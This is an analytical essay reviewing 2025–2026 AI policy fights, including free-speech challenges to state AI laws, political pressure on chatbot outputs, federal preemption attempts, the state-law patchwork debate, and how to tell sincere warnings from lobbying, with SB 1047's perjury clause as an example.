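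Treating AI output as speech would not exempt it from the law, because people can already sue over defamatory speech. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a judge refused to dismiss Robby Starbuck's suit over false statements by Google's AI. OpenAI has raised a First Amendment defense in a suit by a widow who says ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the attack that killed her husband at Florida State University. She disputes that defense, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

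Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026) criticizes an August ruling in San Jose for protecting a platform's decision to block posts but not its decision to recommend them. If judges applied that distinction to chatbots, a model's refusals might get more First Amendment protection than its answers.

The prediction about safety laws is therefore harder to dismiss on constitutional grounds than a similar prediction about newspapers would be. A state that punished a developer because its chatbot ranked presidents would probably lose in court, but the developer would first have to establish that the Constitution protects the chatbot's answers. Courts have long recognized that protection for newspapers, so a state that punished one for publishing the same ranking would almost certainly lose.

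### Required disclosures and informal pressure

Censorship stops someone from speaking or changes what they say. Compelled disclosure makes a company publish something it would rather keep to itself. Both can violate the First Amendment, but courts often accept disclosure rules for businesses. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three tests a court might apply:

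| Test | When a court may use it | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Laws that dictate what someone says, unless an easier test applies | A compelling interest and a narrowly tailored rule, which rarely succeeds |
| Intermediate scrutiny | Commercial speech | A substantial interest, and a rule no more extensive than necessary |
| *Zauderer* review | Factual, uncontroversial disclosures by businesses | A reasonable link to a substantial interest and no undue burden |

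Courts have been applying the most lenient test less often. In 2024 the federal appeals court for California and other western states blocked a law that required social media companies to report on how they handled hate speech and misinformation. The court applied strict scrutiny because companies would have had to address politically fraught subjects in categories chosen by the state. It also blocked a law requiring online services to assess whether children might see harmful content.

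The first test of an AI disclosure law is xAI's challenge to California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. xAI argued that California's real aim was to eliminate certain kinds of bias in that data. Judge Jesus Bernal rejected this argument on 4 March 2026 because the remarks about bias came from a supporter's testimony, and nothing in the law required disclosures about bias or was meant to steer a model's output. He refused to block the law but applied intermediate scrutiny and warned that xAI might still win later. The company appealed, and the Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes the institute's brief in favor of transparency.

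Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to require facts instead of judgments, but a safety framework under SB 53 consists largely of a company's judgments about catastrophic risk. That makes SB 53 more vulnerable in court than a law about data sources. But the reports that courts blocked concerned other people's speech, and a report on whether a model can help build a weapon mostly doesn't.

Officials can also press a company without issuing an order, which lawyers call jawboning. Persuasion is legal, but officials may not threaten to use their legal powers to make private companies suppress speech that the government could not suppress directly. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the National Rifle Association, which said that a New York regulator had pressed insurers to stop serving it because of its views.

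Such pressure is hard to prove. Missouri and Louisiana sued the federal government for pressing social networks to remove posts about COVID-19 and other subjects. In *Murthy v. Missouri* the Supreme Court held that the plaintiffs could not sue because they had not shown that the pressure harmed them. A company that the government pressed directly would have a stronger case, but it may prefer to comply.

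### Missouri's demands over a ranking of presidents

In July 2025 Andrew Bailey, Missouri's Republican attorney general, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta. He alleged that their chatbots had put Donald Trump last when asked to rank the five most recent presidents on antisemitism. Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* describes the letters.

Bailey argued under consumer protection law that the companies had promised the public factual, unbiased answers, so a misleading answer could be a deceptive business practice. He demanded "all documents" about suppressing or down-ranking inputs to produce a curated response, a request that could have covered most of the paperwork on training a model.

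The legal theory was very weak, because which president did best on antisemitism is a matter of opinion. Genevieve Lakier, a First Amendment scholar, told Platformer that an attorney general cannot use the threat of a consumer case to change how a company's product ranks presidents. Bailey had also helped lead *Murthy*, the case in which his state objected to federal pressure on social networks.

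No penalty or court ruling from the inquiry appears to have become public by December 2026, but that does not prove the inquiry failed. Evelyn Douek of Stanford Law School pointed out that the senders of such letters often aren't trying to win in court, because the resulting documents can embarrass a company into changing its policies. OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft either declined to comment to Platformer or did not reply.

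### The order against "woke AI"

On 23 July 2025, two weeks after Bailey's letters became public, Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles (Federal Register, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, 2025). A model must be "truth-seeking", which includes putting historical accuracy first and admitting uncertainty. It must also be ideologically neutral, meaning its developer has not deliberately built in partisan judgments, except where users ask for them or can readily see them.

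Contracts must include both principles. If an agency ends a contract because the vendor failed to comply and did not fix the problem within a reasonable time, the vendor pays to remove the system. The order allows exceptions for national security systems.

Trump gave some real examples of distorted output, including a model that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings in pictures. But neutrality is an odd word for his order, which lists critical race theory, unconscious bias and systemic racism among its suspect concepts and has no matching list of ideas from the right.

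A government may choose what it buys, and the order says that the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market. The order also lets companies comply with the neutrality principle fairly easily, by disclosing documents such as the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a user's question. A company could give federal customers separate instructions without changing everyone else's.

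The pressure could still affect the version the public uses, since developers usually train one underlying model for all customers. Trump evidently wanted this, since at the signing he encouraged all American companies to reject "poisonous Marxism" in their technology, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company changed its model's answers in response, because companies have no duty to explain such changes.

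### Colorado and the meaning of "truthful outputs"

In his December 2025 order on state AI laws, Trump objected that Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination might "force AI models to produce false results" to avoid treating or affecting protected groups differently. He told the Commerce Department to identify state laws that require models to alter "truthful outputs", along with disclosure laws that might violate the First Amendment. He also told the Federal Trade Commission to explain when its ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that require such alterations.

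Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Tries to Thwart “Onerous” AI State Regulation* (2025) notes that the order never defines a truthful output. This is a serious gap. Suppose a program that screens job applicants predicts that people from one neighborhood will leave sooner. The prediction may match past data and still lead an employer to reject applicants in a way that anti-discrimination law forbids. Colorado's law was about the employer's decision. Changing the program's score would not make its output false in the ordinary sense, unless one treats the original score as a fact.

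Bailey and Trump both relied on laws against deception. Bailey accused companies of deceiving consumers when their chatbots gave what he considered the wrong answer, while Trump wanted the commission to treat changes a state required as possible deception. Either approach would have officials decide which answers are true.

xAI sued Colorado over its AI law on 9 April 2026, claiming that the law compelled speech and discriminated by viewpoint, among other objections listed in Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. Bloomberg Law's *Elon Musk’s xAI Sues Colorado Over AI Anti-Discrimination Law* (2026) quotes the company's claim that developers would have to "embed the state's preferred views into the very fabric of AI systems".

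The Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit two weeks later. It was the administration's first court action against a state AI law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction*. Accounts of the department's argument differ. McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor’s enforcement blocked* lists compelled speech among the department's claims, whereas Barnes & Thornburg describes a complaint about equal protection.

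No judge ruled on the speech claims. On 27 April the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado (2026) paused the case until xAI asked for an injunction, which xAI was to do after Colorado finished its rules or replaced the law. Colorado then replaced the law with a version that takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to LawFuel's *Colorado AI Act 2026*. The suit may have helped persuade legislators to replace the law, but they had already delayed the original twice.

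xAI also sued Minnesota in July 2026 over its ban on "nudification" tools, which alter photographs to undress people. Masnick and Gellis's *strict scrutiny*, a collection of posts on Techdirt, condemns the tools but calls the ban "ridiculously overbroad". Minnesota was openly regulating a kind of image and had no need of a frontier safety law to do it.

| Measure or action | Power used | Who used it | Result by December 2026 |
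|---|---|---|---|
| Demands over rankings of Trump, July 2025 | State consumer protection law | Missouri's attorney general | No known penalty |
| "Woke AI" order, July 2025 | Federal procurement | Trump | New terms for federal contracts |
| Complaint about "false results", December 2025 | Federal consumer protection law and lawsuits | Trump | The Justice Department joined xAI against Colorado |
| Colorado's AI Act, passed in 2024 | Anti-discrimination law | Colorado's legislature | Replaced with no ruling on speech |
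| AB 2013, in effect since January 2026 | Training-data disclosure law | California's legislature | xAI failed to block it at first and appealed |
| Minnesota's nudification ban | Ban on a type of image tool | Minnesota's legislature | xAI sued in July 2026 |

### Whether the fear is still sound

None of these powers comes from a frontier safety law, and no government appears to have used such a law to control a model's political content. Neither the Midas Project's accusation under SB 53 nor the EU AI Office's first formal questions concerned political opinions, and the New York and Illinois laws are not yet in force.

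The definitions help explain this. SB 53 kept SB 1047's focus on mass harm but dropped the catch-all clause, leaving a closed list of dangers. The critic's fictional governor could not use that list against an image that insults a politician, because the image would not kill 50 people or destroy $1 billion of property. For someone worried about censorship, the wording of a safety law therefore matters more than whether a state has one.

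European law gives the critics more support because it covers harmful manipulation, a risk with no threshold of deaths or damage that an outsider can check. Honest people disagree about where persuasion becomes manipulation, so an official who wanted to suppress a political message could at least argue that it was manipulative. But the Code calls for companies to assess the risk across a whole model, and it doesn't list opinions for officials to remove.

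Narrow definitions don't protect against pressure that never reaches a court. In June 2026 OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and the White House has kept its framework for reviewing new models secret. An official who sees a model before release could bring up its answers about the president while discussing its hacking ability. The company would have good reason to listen, particularly after a court found that the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for its public criticism. If the company quietly changed the answers, there might be no written record.

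Politicians of both parties have been accused of this kind of pressure. *Rep. Hageman Introduces Bill to Hold Federal Employees Accountable for AI Censorship*, from the office of Wyoming Republican Harriet Hageman, cites a House subcommittee's finding that the Biden administration had coerced AI developers into suppressing content. Hageman wants to let people seek redress when federal employees censor AI. The Trump administration asked Congress for such protection in March 2026, eight months after issuing its own order on "woke AI".

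A safety law could make it easier for officials to pressure companies in private, because it puts them in regular contact. It could also help companies resist that pressure if it spells out what officials may ask for and lets companies take them to court. The 2026 review has the regular contact without the public rules, which is worse for free speech than SB 53's published reports.

By December 2026, the prediction that frontier safety laws would become tools of censorship had not come true for SB 53 or the EU rules. The broader prediction, that governments would try to control what AI says about politics, was partly right. Officials did try, but they used consumer protection and procurement powers that did not depend on frontier safety laws. Andreessen had expected the pressure to come from people who wanted AI to suppress offensive content. Much of it came instead from officials who accused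 AI companies of bias against Trump and his supporters.

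## Warnings that federal preemption would erase state AI laws

Supporters of AI regulation have also made a slippery-slope prediction. Since May 2025, many have warned that a temporary federal pause on state AI laws would become permanent and that Congress would not replace those laws, leaving Americans with no binding AI rules from either level of government.

### Who gave the warning, and when

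The warnings began in May 2025, when House Republicans proposed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, responded that month that lawmakers had already stalled on social media safeguards for a decade. On 16 May, forty state attorneys general from both parties told Congress that the proposal contained no federal rules to replace the state rules it would block. On 3 June, 260 state legislators from all fifty states wrote that the ban would keep them from responding to new problems. Two days later, Amodei argued in the *New York Times* that without a federal plan, states would be unable to act and the country would have no national policy.

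A second attempt at preemption that autumn prompted another letter to Congress. Weaver and Cease's *2025's Most Notable State AG Activity By The Numbers* counts 36 attorneys general who signed it, while Orrick's *State Attorney General Update* (2025) counts 32 on what is apparently the same letter, dated 25 November. The signatories wrote that AI posed significant risks, "notably to the most vulnerable among us, our children".

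Most of these people objected to the ban's direct effect, since it would have blocked state laws from the first day. Carson's comparison came closer to a slippery-slope argument because it described a sequence of steps, in which Congress fails to act while the ban lasts and then finds it easier to extend the ban than to write rules.

Congress has extended temporary bans before. In 1998 it barred states from taxing internet access for three years, kept renewing the ban, and made it permanent in 2016. In 2004 it barred federal aviation officials from setting most safety rules for passengers on private spacecraft until 2012, and it has since extended that ban to 2028. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, an early advocate of a "learning period" for AI, cited both laws as models. The spaceflight ban is closer to what Carson feared, and the tax ban is a weaker precedent because a lost state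 tax doesn't need a federal rule to replace it.

### Three ways to displace a state law

A federal statute is the strongest instrument, and in it Congress decides how much state law to displace. Congress can set a ceiling, which stops states from going further than federal law, or a floor, which lets them adopt stricter rules but not weaker ones. It can also impose a moratorium, which stops states from acting even if there are no federal rules.

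Congress can also attach a condition to federal money. A state that refuses the condition keeps its law but loses the funds. The Supreme Court requires Congress to state such conditions clearly and relate them to the purpose of the spending. In 2012 it rejected a condition on Medicaid funding because states had too much to lose by refusing. An agency cannot add a condition unless Congress has authorized it to.

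The Justice Department can sue to strike down a state law, usually by arguing that a company cannot obey both the state law and a federal one, or that the state law obstructs what Congress set out to do. That is hard to argue about frontier AI, because Congress has passed no frontier AI law for a state law to conflict with. The department could argue instead that the state is interfering with interstate commerce. But in 2023 the Supreme Court rejected such a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from closely confined pigs, even though most of the farmers affected were in other states.

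A president can order federal officials to file lawsuits, set conditions that the law allows, and draft a bill for Congress. But as Mondaq's *Navigating the Emerging Federal-State AI Showdown* explains, state laws stay in effect until a court strikes them down or Congress preempts them.

### The attempts in Congress

The House passed the ten-year ban on 22 May 2025, by a single vote, as part of Trump's tax and spending bill. It would have stopped states from enforcing almost any law aimed at AI models or automated decisions. Senate rules limit such bills to budget matters, so Ted Cruz made the ban a condition for receiving broadband money. In late June he and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, agreed to shorten it to five years and exempt some kinds of law, including child safety. Blackburn then abandoned the deal and proposed removing the ban. The Senate agreed on 1 July, by 99 votes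 to 1. Cruz voted for removal once he had lost, so not all 99 votes reflected opposition to the ban.

House leaders tried again in November, looking for a way to put preemption into the annual defense bill. They gave up in early December, and Trump signed his order against state AI laws on the 11th.

Obernolte and Trahan released the next serious proposal, a draft of the Great American AI Act, on 4 June 2026. It would have barred states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Unlike the 2025 ban, it would have put federal duties on large developers in exchange. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that House Democrats rejected it within hours and that unions and consumer advocates also opposed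 it. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

Seven weeks later the same two sponsors introduced the much narrower FRONTIER Act. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the bill would bar states from putting new substantive obligations on AI developers in only three areas: risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States would keep their general laws, their protections for minors, their rules for businesses and people who use AI, and control of what they buy.

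On 19 November Trahan went further and proposed "floor preemption", under which the federal bill would override weaker state laws but leave in place those that protect people more.

| Date | Proposal | State laws it would displace | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| May to July 2025 | Ten-year moratorium | Nearly all laws aimed at AI | Senate removed it, 99–1 |
| November to December 2025 | Addition to the defense bill | No agreed terms | House leaders dropped it |
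| June 2026 | Great American AI Act draft | Laws on developing AI models, for three years | Sponsors replaced it |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act | New duties on developers in three areas | Pending |
| November 2026 | Trahan's revision | Laws weaker than the federal bill | Proposed |

Under a federal floor, judges or officials would have to make difficult comparisons. A state law might give companies longer to report incidents but require them to report more kinds, and the proposal's success would depend on who decided whether that law was "more protective". Amodei's November plan would also keep stronger state laws in most areas. In September, outsiders could not yet check how the Senate negotiators' bill would affect stronger state laws, because it was unpublished.

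The proposals became narrower over eighteen months, contrary to fears of a slide toward total preemption. Republicans needed Democratic votes to pass a statute, and Democrats would not give up state laws without getting something in return. But House leaders were trying again to preempt state laws less than five months after the 99–1 vote.

Critics also had good reason to doubt that the pause was meant to be temporary. In his December order, Trump called for a national framework that "must forbid State laws that conflict" with his policy, and he set no end date for it. Volokh's reason for distrusting a small measure, that its backers want a larger one, applies to a three-year freeze as well as to a reporting duty.

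Congress never enacted a temporary pause on state AI laws, so the prediction that one would become permanent is untested. The complaint that Congress would offer nothing in return was accurate about the 2025 moratorium but not about the FRONTIER Act, which would substitute audits and emergency orders for the state rules it preempted.

### What became of the December order

Trump gave his officials a series of tasks in the order, several of which depended on one another.

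| Task | Deadline | What had happened by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Attorney general creates a task force to sue states | 10 January 2026 | Created on 9 January |
| Commerce publishes a list of "onerous" state AI laws | 11 March | Still missing in the spring, and apparently since |
| Commerce makes listed states ineligible for leftover broadband money | 11 March | No state known to have lost money over an AI law |
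| Federal Trade Commission explains when federal law overrides state rules on AI output | 11 March | Draft statement on 1 July, not yet final |
| Federal Communications Commission considers a national disclosure standard | 90 days after the Commerce list | Depends on the list |
| White House advisers recommend a preemption law | None | Published on 20 March |

Jenner & Block noted in the spring that the Commerce Department had missed its deadline for the list. The delay held up many of the other steps. Until the list is published, no state is formally "onerous", and the Federal Communications Commission's 90-day period does not begin.

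The trade commission's draft policy statement suggested that a law like Colorado's AI Act was "impliedly preempted" to the extent that it conflicted with a federal regulatory scheme. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) replied on 31 July that the commission has no authority to preempt state law. Its executive director, Alan Butler, had made much the same point about the president in December. In a policy statement, an agency mostly explains how it reads the law, and a judge would not have to agree. Colorado had replaced its law seven weeks before the draft came out.

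### The Justice Department in court

The attorney general created the task force in a memo to all Justice Department staff, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026). The task force does not appear to have filed a lawsuit of its own, but the department has supported two by Elon Musk's xAI.

The Justice Department's first case was the Colorado one, which it joined in April. Its announcement did not mention the task force (Justice Department, 2026). The department argued that Colorado violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection by making companies prevent unintended disparities between groups while exempting programs meant to increase diversity. Jenner & Block observed that the complaint did not discuss the law's effects across state lines, which Trump had complained about in his order. The case therefore did little to test the order's main arguments against state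 AI laws.

In August the Justice Department filed in support of xAI's challenge to Minnesota's ban on nudification tools, according to Constantin (2026), *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*. Judge Donovan Frank refused to block the law, mainly because xAI had waited to sue until nearly three months after the governor signed it, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. He did not decide whether xAI was likely to win on free speech grounds, and the company appealed the same day. Klasfeld (2026), in *Musk’s company loses fight on ‘nudification’ ban*, described the ruling as a defeat for the department too.

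The Minnesota filing supports the critics on one point. Trump's order said preemption should leave alone child safety, data centers and state governments' own use of AI, and many people took this as a promise. In the text the White House published, that list restricts only the bill that Trump's advisers were to write, and the task force may sue over any state AI law. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that the White House had also said it would not target laws that protect consumers and children. Two months after that report, the department opposed a law against making sexual images of people without their consent.

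By December 2026 no court appeared to have struck down a state AI law at the administration's request. In November the Justice Department announced a second AI task force, which has the different job of coordinating the department's enforcement against people who misuse AI (Dille, 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*).

### Whether states lost money

The broadband program, which Congress created in 2021, mainly pays for building internet networks. Trump's condition applied to the money left over after construction, and only "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". That legal limit matters because Congress wrote no condition about AI into the program.

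Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026) put the delayed money at about $20 billion and reported that the official in charge, Arielle Roth, promised guidance "this summer". In early September her agency said more guidance was not coming soon (Neenan, *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says*, 2026). At the end of the month six senators, including Republicans and Democrats, were still asking for it (Keith, *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*, 2026).

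The delay affected states that had no AI laws, so it was not a penalty for passing them. California accepted its broadband grant in November with SB 53 in force. *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions* (Neenan, 2026) reports that the federal conditions the state disputed were about net neutrality and the duties of telephone companies. Still, a legislator in a rural state who did not know what an AI law might cost had a reason to wait, so the threat could discourage such laws even if no one carried it out.

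### What states did in the meantime

The best count of state activity is *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, by Scott Babwah Brennen (2026), who runs a technology policy center at New York University. Brennen found that states had enacted 109 AI laws by 1 July 2026, compared with 121 by the same date in 2025. The number of states that had passed at least one fell more sharply, from 39 to 29, although ten of the states that had not yet passed one were still in session.

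Federal pressure may explain some of that fall, but Brennen found no clear pattern. States under full Republican control were only slightly less likely to have enacted new AI laws than states under full Democratic control, at 61% and 69%. States without new AI laws had about $179 million more broadband money at stake on average. But Brennen expected California to enact a new AI law before the end of the year. If it did, that change alone would leave the states with new laws having about $94 million more at stake on average.

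The subjects of state AI laws changed more than the totals did. Legislators passed 14 laws on companion chatbots and similar products, eight of them in states under full Republican control, and 28 laws on data centers. Trump's order had listed child safety and data centers among the subjects that preemption should leave alone. Both would probably have attracted attention anyway, but the order may have steered legislators toward them.

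Broad laws against algorithmic discrimination did much worse. Colorado agreed not to enforce its law against xAI while the case was paused, and on 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based mainly on notices to consumers. EPIC complained that the replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements". Polis had expressed reservations when he signed the original in 2024, so the lawsuit probably hastened a change he already wanted and may have made it larger.

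In February 2026, the White House told Utah's Republican leaders that it opposed a transparency bill for frontier developers sponsored by Republican legislator Doug Fiefia. The bill failed. This is stronger evidence of federal influence than the Colorado case, because Utah Republicans had more reason to heed the president than to fear a federal lawsuit.

Frontier laws fared better in states that Democrats control. According to the Institute for Family Studies (2026), a conservative think tank, administration officials had singled out New York's RAISE Act as a threat. But the Justice Department does not appear to have sued New York, California or Illinois over their frontier laws. Illinois passed its law almost unanimously after Trump signed his order. "I don't know if you've met Illinois, but we're pretty independent," its sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, told the Associated Press. Connecticut also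 adopted whistleblower protection for employees of frontier developers.

The prediction that federal preemption would erase state AI laws had therefore not come true by December 2026. A weaker version, that the federal government would use threats to discourage or dilute some of them, was partly right. Butler's legal objection helps explain the difference. The president had no power to cancel state laws, but legislators could still decide that a fight with him was not worth having.

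### The patchwork prediction

Supporters of preemption predicted instead that, without a single national rule, a patchwork of state laws would cripple AI developers. Trump's order described fifty different regulatory regimes, and David Sacks said that fifty states were "going in fifty different directions", citing about 1,200 bills introduced in 2026.

The number of bills is a poor measure of what companies must do. The Institute for Family Studies points out that states enacted only 136 of 1,136 AI bills in an earlier count, or about 12%. *AI Regulation in 2026* (Niparko, 2026) cites the National Conference of State Legislatures, which counted 1,539 bills and 280 enacted laws in 2026, a higher rate of 18%. That is many more laws than Brennen found by July, partly because the count covers more of the year and perhaps because it includes more kinds of law. Many state AI laws have little to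 do with developers. *More Than 1,000 AI Bills Later, Here’s What States Are Actually Doing* (Jamison and Palacios Figueroa, 2026) found that legislators mostly worked on concrete matters such as consumer protection and how state agencies use AI.

The patchwork facing a frontier developer consists mainly of three state laws with similar definitions and the same revenue threshold. Where the laws differ, a company can usually comply by following the strictest rule everywhere, which means reporting incidents by the earliest deadline and paying for the Illinois audit. OpenAI's support for the New York and Illinois laws suggests that it found this manageable.

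Small companies have a better case. Engine, a group that represents startups, argues in *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) that inconsistency between state rules is a bigger problem than any single rule, because a company with users in a dozen states may face a dozen sets of obligations. Most state chatbot laws build on the California and New York laws of 2025, so one warning that the user is talking to a machine may satisfy several states. But the laws differ on age checks and parental supervision, which could force a small company to build separate versions of its product.

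Nobody appears to have measured what these differences cost AI companies. The best-known estimate of this kind is about privacy laws. In 2022 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that generally favors light regulation, projected that if all fifty states passed their own privacy laws, businesses would spend between $98 billion and $112 billion a year complying with other states' rules. By 2025 only about twenty states had a comprehensive privacy law.

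The pending federal bills would also do little for the startups that Engine represents. The FRONTIER Act would displace state duties that fall mostly on a handful of very large developers. States could still protect minors, regulate businesses that use AI, and enforce their general consumer laws. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* describes how eight state attorneys general used such laws to sue OpenAI on 14 October 2026, each in their own state's courts. A company could still face different lawsuits in different states if Congress passed the bill.

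The prediction that a patchwork of state laws would cripple frontier developers had not come true by December 2026, since they kept releasing new models as the laws spread. The laws do burden startups, but no one has measured by how much. In 2025 the Senate rejected the moratorium that would have removed most of that burden.

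## Telling sincere fears from lobbying

Many people who made these predictions stood to gain or lose money from the laws. That is a reason to check their claims, but it doesn't prove them wrong. Andreessen Horowitz had invested in nearly 100 AI companies when it complained that SB 1047's amended shutdown clause still covered models outside their developers' control. Lawmakers then fixed the wording. Techdirt had no obvious financial stake in the bill, but it attacked a requirement that lawmakers had already removed.

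Motive matters more when nobody can check the claim itself, as with Andreessen's account of his 2024 meetings with Biden officials, or a forecast about the next decade. A listener then has to ask whether the speaker would have given the same warning if there were no danger. Bayes' rule turns that question into a ratio:

strength of a warning = P(warning | danger) / P(warning | no danger)

Suppose you put the chance of a slippery slope at 20% (all the numbers here are invented). A trade group that fights nearly every regulation might warn of a slippery slope 95% of the time if the danger were real and 90% of the time if it weren't. The ratio of those rates is about 1.06, so the warning should raise your estimate only to about 21%. A scholar who often supports regulation might give the same warning 60% of the time if the danger were real and 10% if it weren't. That ratio is 6, so your estimate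 should rise to 60%. The trade group may still be right, but you would have to judge that from its arguments.

### Five tests

Nobody can observe a motive directly. But sincere critics and hired ones tend to behave differently when circumstances change, and outsiders can sometimes see the difference:

- Someone who fears government power over AI should object to it whichever party holds the presidency.
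- A sincere critic should tell officials in private roughly what they tell the public.
- People who learn that they have made a false claim should correct it, especially with the officials they gave it to.
- When lawmakers meet a critic's objections, the critic should support the narrower bill or explain what is still wrong with it.
- A position that costs the speaker money, allies or access is less likely to be a pose.

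### NetChoice and the two presidents

NetChoice attacked Biden's 2023 order as a threat to every AI investment. When Trump signed his own order in June 2026, NetChoice objected to its vagueness and the precedent it set. Patrick Hedger, the group's director of policy, expected a light touch from Trump "as long as he is in office" but feared the order's program would not stay voluntary under later presidents.

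NetChoice's criticism of an order from a president whose agenda it supports is some evidence that its fear was sincere. But the group was easier on Trump than it had been on Biden, because it attributed the whole danger to future administrations, even though Hegseth had tried to cut Anthropic off from every military contractor three months earlier. Lutnick's letter to the company came ten days after NetChoice's statement. The prediction about later presidents is untested, but it wasn't far-fetched. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) also argued that the order ruled out mandatory licensing while building the scaffolding for it.

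In 2023 Axios noticed that NetChoice members Meta, Google and Amazon also belonged to industry groups that welcomed Biden's order. The trade group TechNet said the order would "strengthen America's AI leadership". A year later TechNet opposed SB 1047, arguing that federal officials were already dealing with AI safety. Lovely lists Google, Amazon, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic among TechNet's members.

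A company could get credit for welcoming regulation while its trade group fought that regulation on its behalf. This doesn't prove that anyone planned it, since trade groups often take positions that some members dislike. Anthropic was negotiating amendments to SB 1047 while TechNet opposed the bill.

Free-market scholars were more consistent. Thierer and Huddleston criticized federal pressure on AI companies under both presidents. In *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance*, published by the American Enterprise Institute, Rinehart (2026) wrote that under Trump the freedom to train and release models was giving way to "an ad hoc licensing regime."

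### Dean Ball's record

Dean Ball opposed SB 1047 from its first week, and his record is relevant to most of the five tests. After Wiener amended the bill in August 2024, Ball gave his remaining objections in Hyperdimensional's *SB 1047 is Amended*. He thought the new board had inherited the Frontier Model Division's main functions and that its guidelines would become rules in practice. He also expected the bill to hurt open models by requiring developers to describe, in a yearly letter, how their safety plans might fail. He called the bill "clearly setting the stage for future regulation".

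The same post contains things a lobbyist would probably have left out. Ball called Anthropic's proposed amendments sensible and admitted he might just be reacting badly to any compromise on a bill he had always disliked. He conceded that if AI became as dangerous as the bill's supporters feared, the amended version would be "among the lightest touch ways" to respond. He promised to change his mind if he saw new evidence.

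Dean Ball then worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, and by May 2026 he had changed some of his views. He and Ben Buchanan, who had advised Biden on AI, wrote a newspaper article calling for mandatory safety audits of frontier models, according to AI Law Wiki (2026). This was less of a reversal than it looks, because in 2024 he had said that audits might be a good idea in the long run but were a job for the federal government. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, he speaks well of the transparency rules in the California, New York and Illinois laws.

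Ball also criticized the administration he had served. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* quotes him describing the White House's limits on who could use Mythos as "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime". Techdirt's *Trump's AI Oversight Plan Is Everything VCs Claimed To Hate* quotes him as saying that federal policy on frontier AI was on a worse course than under Biden. When Trump signed the June order, Ball argued that its voluntary program was really an involuntary licensing system. Later that month, in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), he complained that "nobody knows what the requirements are to get licensed", not even the administration.

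On 18 June, between those two statements, Ball announced that he was joining OpenAI to lead a team working on frontier policy and the company's internal governance (Axios, *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI*, 2026). Eight days later he argued that every week of government delay hurts AI companies because they earn most of a new model's profits in its first few months (quoted in Willison, 2026). The argument may be correct, but his new employer would also have wanted him to make it. His earlier criticism of the Mythos limits is better evidence of his own views, although he may already have been talking to OpenAI by then.

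### Whether SB 1047 would have jailed developers

Y Combinator organized a letter from startups in 2024 warning that under SB 1047 developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse". The warning came from a real clause. In the California Legislature's text of 3 July 2024, a developer had to certify its compliance to the state under penalty of perjury, within 30 days of releasing a model and every year after that. The chief technology officer or someone more senior had to sign the yearly certificate, which had to cover:

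- the critical harms that the model might reasonably cause, and how serious they could be;
- the risk that the company's safety plan would fail to prevent them;
- how the signer had checked that the company was complying.

Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) explains that perjury under California law means willfully stating that something is true while knowing it to be false. Suppose an officer swore that a model could not help anyone make a biological weapon, and a terrorist then used it to make one. This would not have been perjury if the officer had believed the statement, but a prosecutor could have brought a case if the officer had read an internal test showing the opposite and hidden it. Someone who fails to anticipate a misuse does not know about it, so Y Combinator's claim was false.

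Other opponents were more careful. Andreessen Horowitz's *SB 1047 What You Need to Know with Anjney Midha* warned that misrepresenting a model's capabilities to the state could lead to jail, which was true of deliberate misrepresentation. Ng's letter, *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, suggested developers could rely on expert advice to show they had not meant to lie. But Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* described a hypothetical perjury investigation of a company whose model had merely written a hacker's phishing email.

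Wiener replied to the two investment firms on 1 July in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024), writing, "Good faith mistakes are not perjury." A month later Andreessen Horowitz conceded that he was "generally correct" about purposeful conduct. Its remaining objection was that officers would have to swear to judgments about vague risks and might face charges for omitting one. It predicted that lawyers would tell companies to list every conceivable danger, making the certificates less informative.

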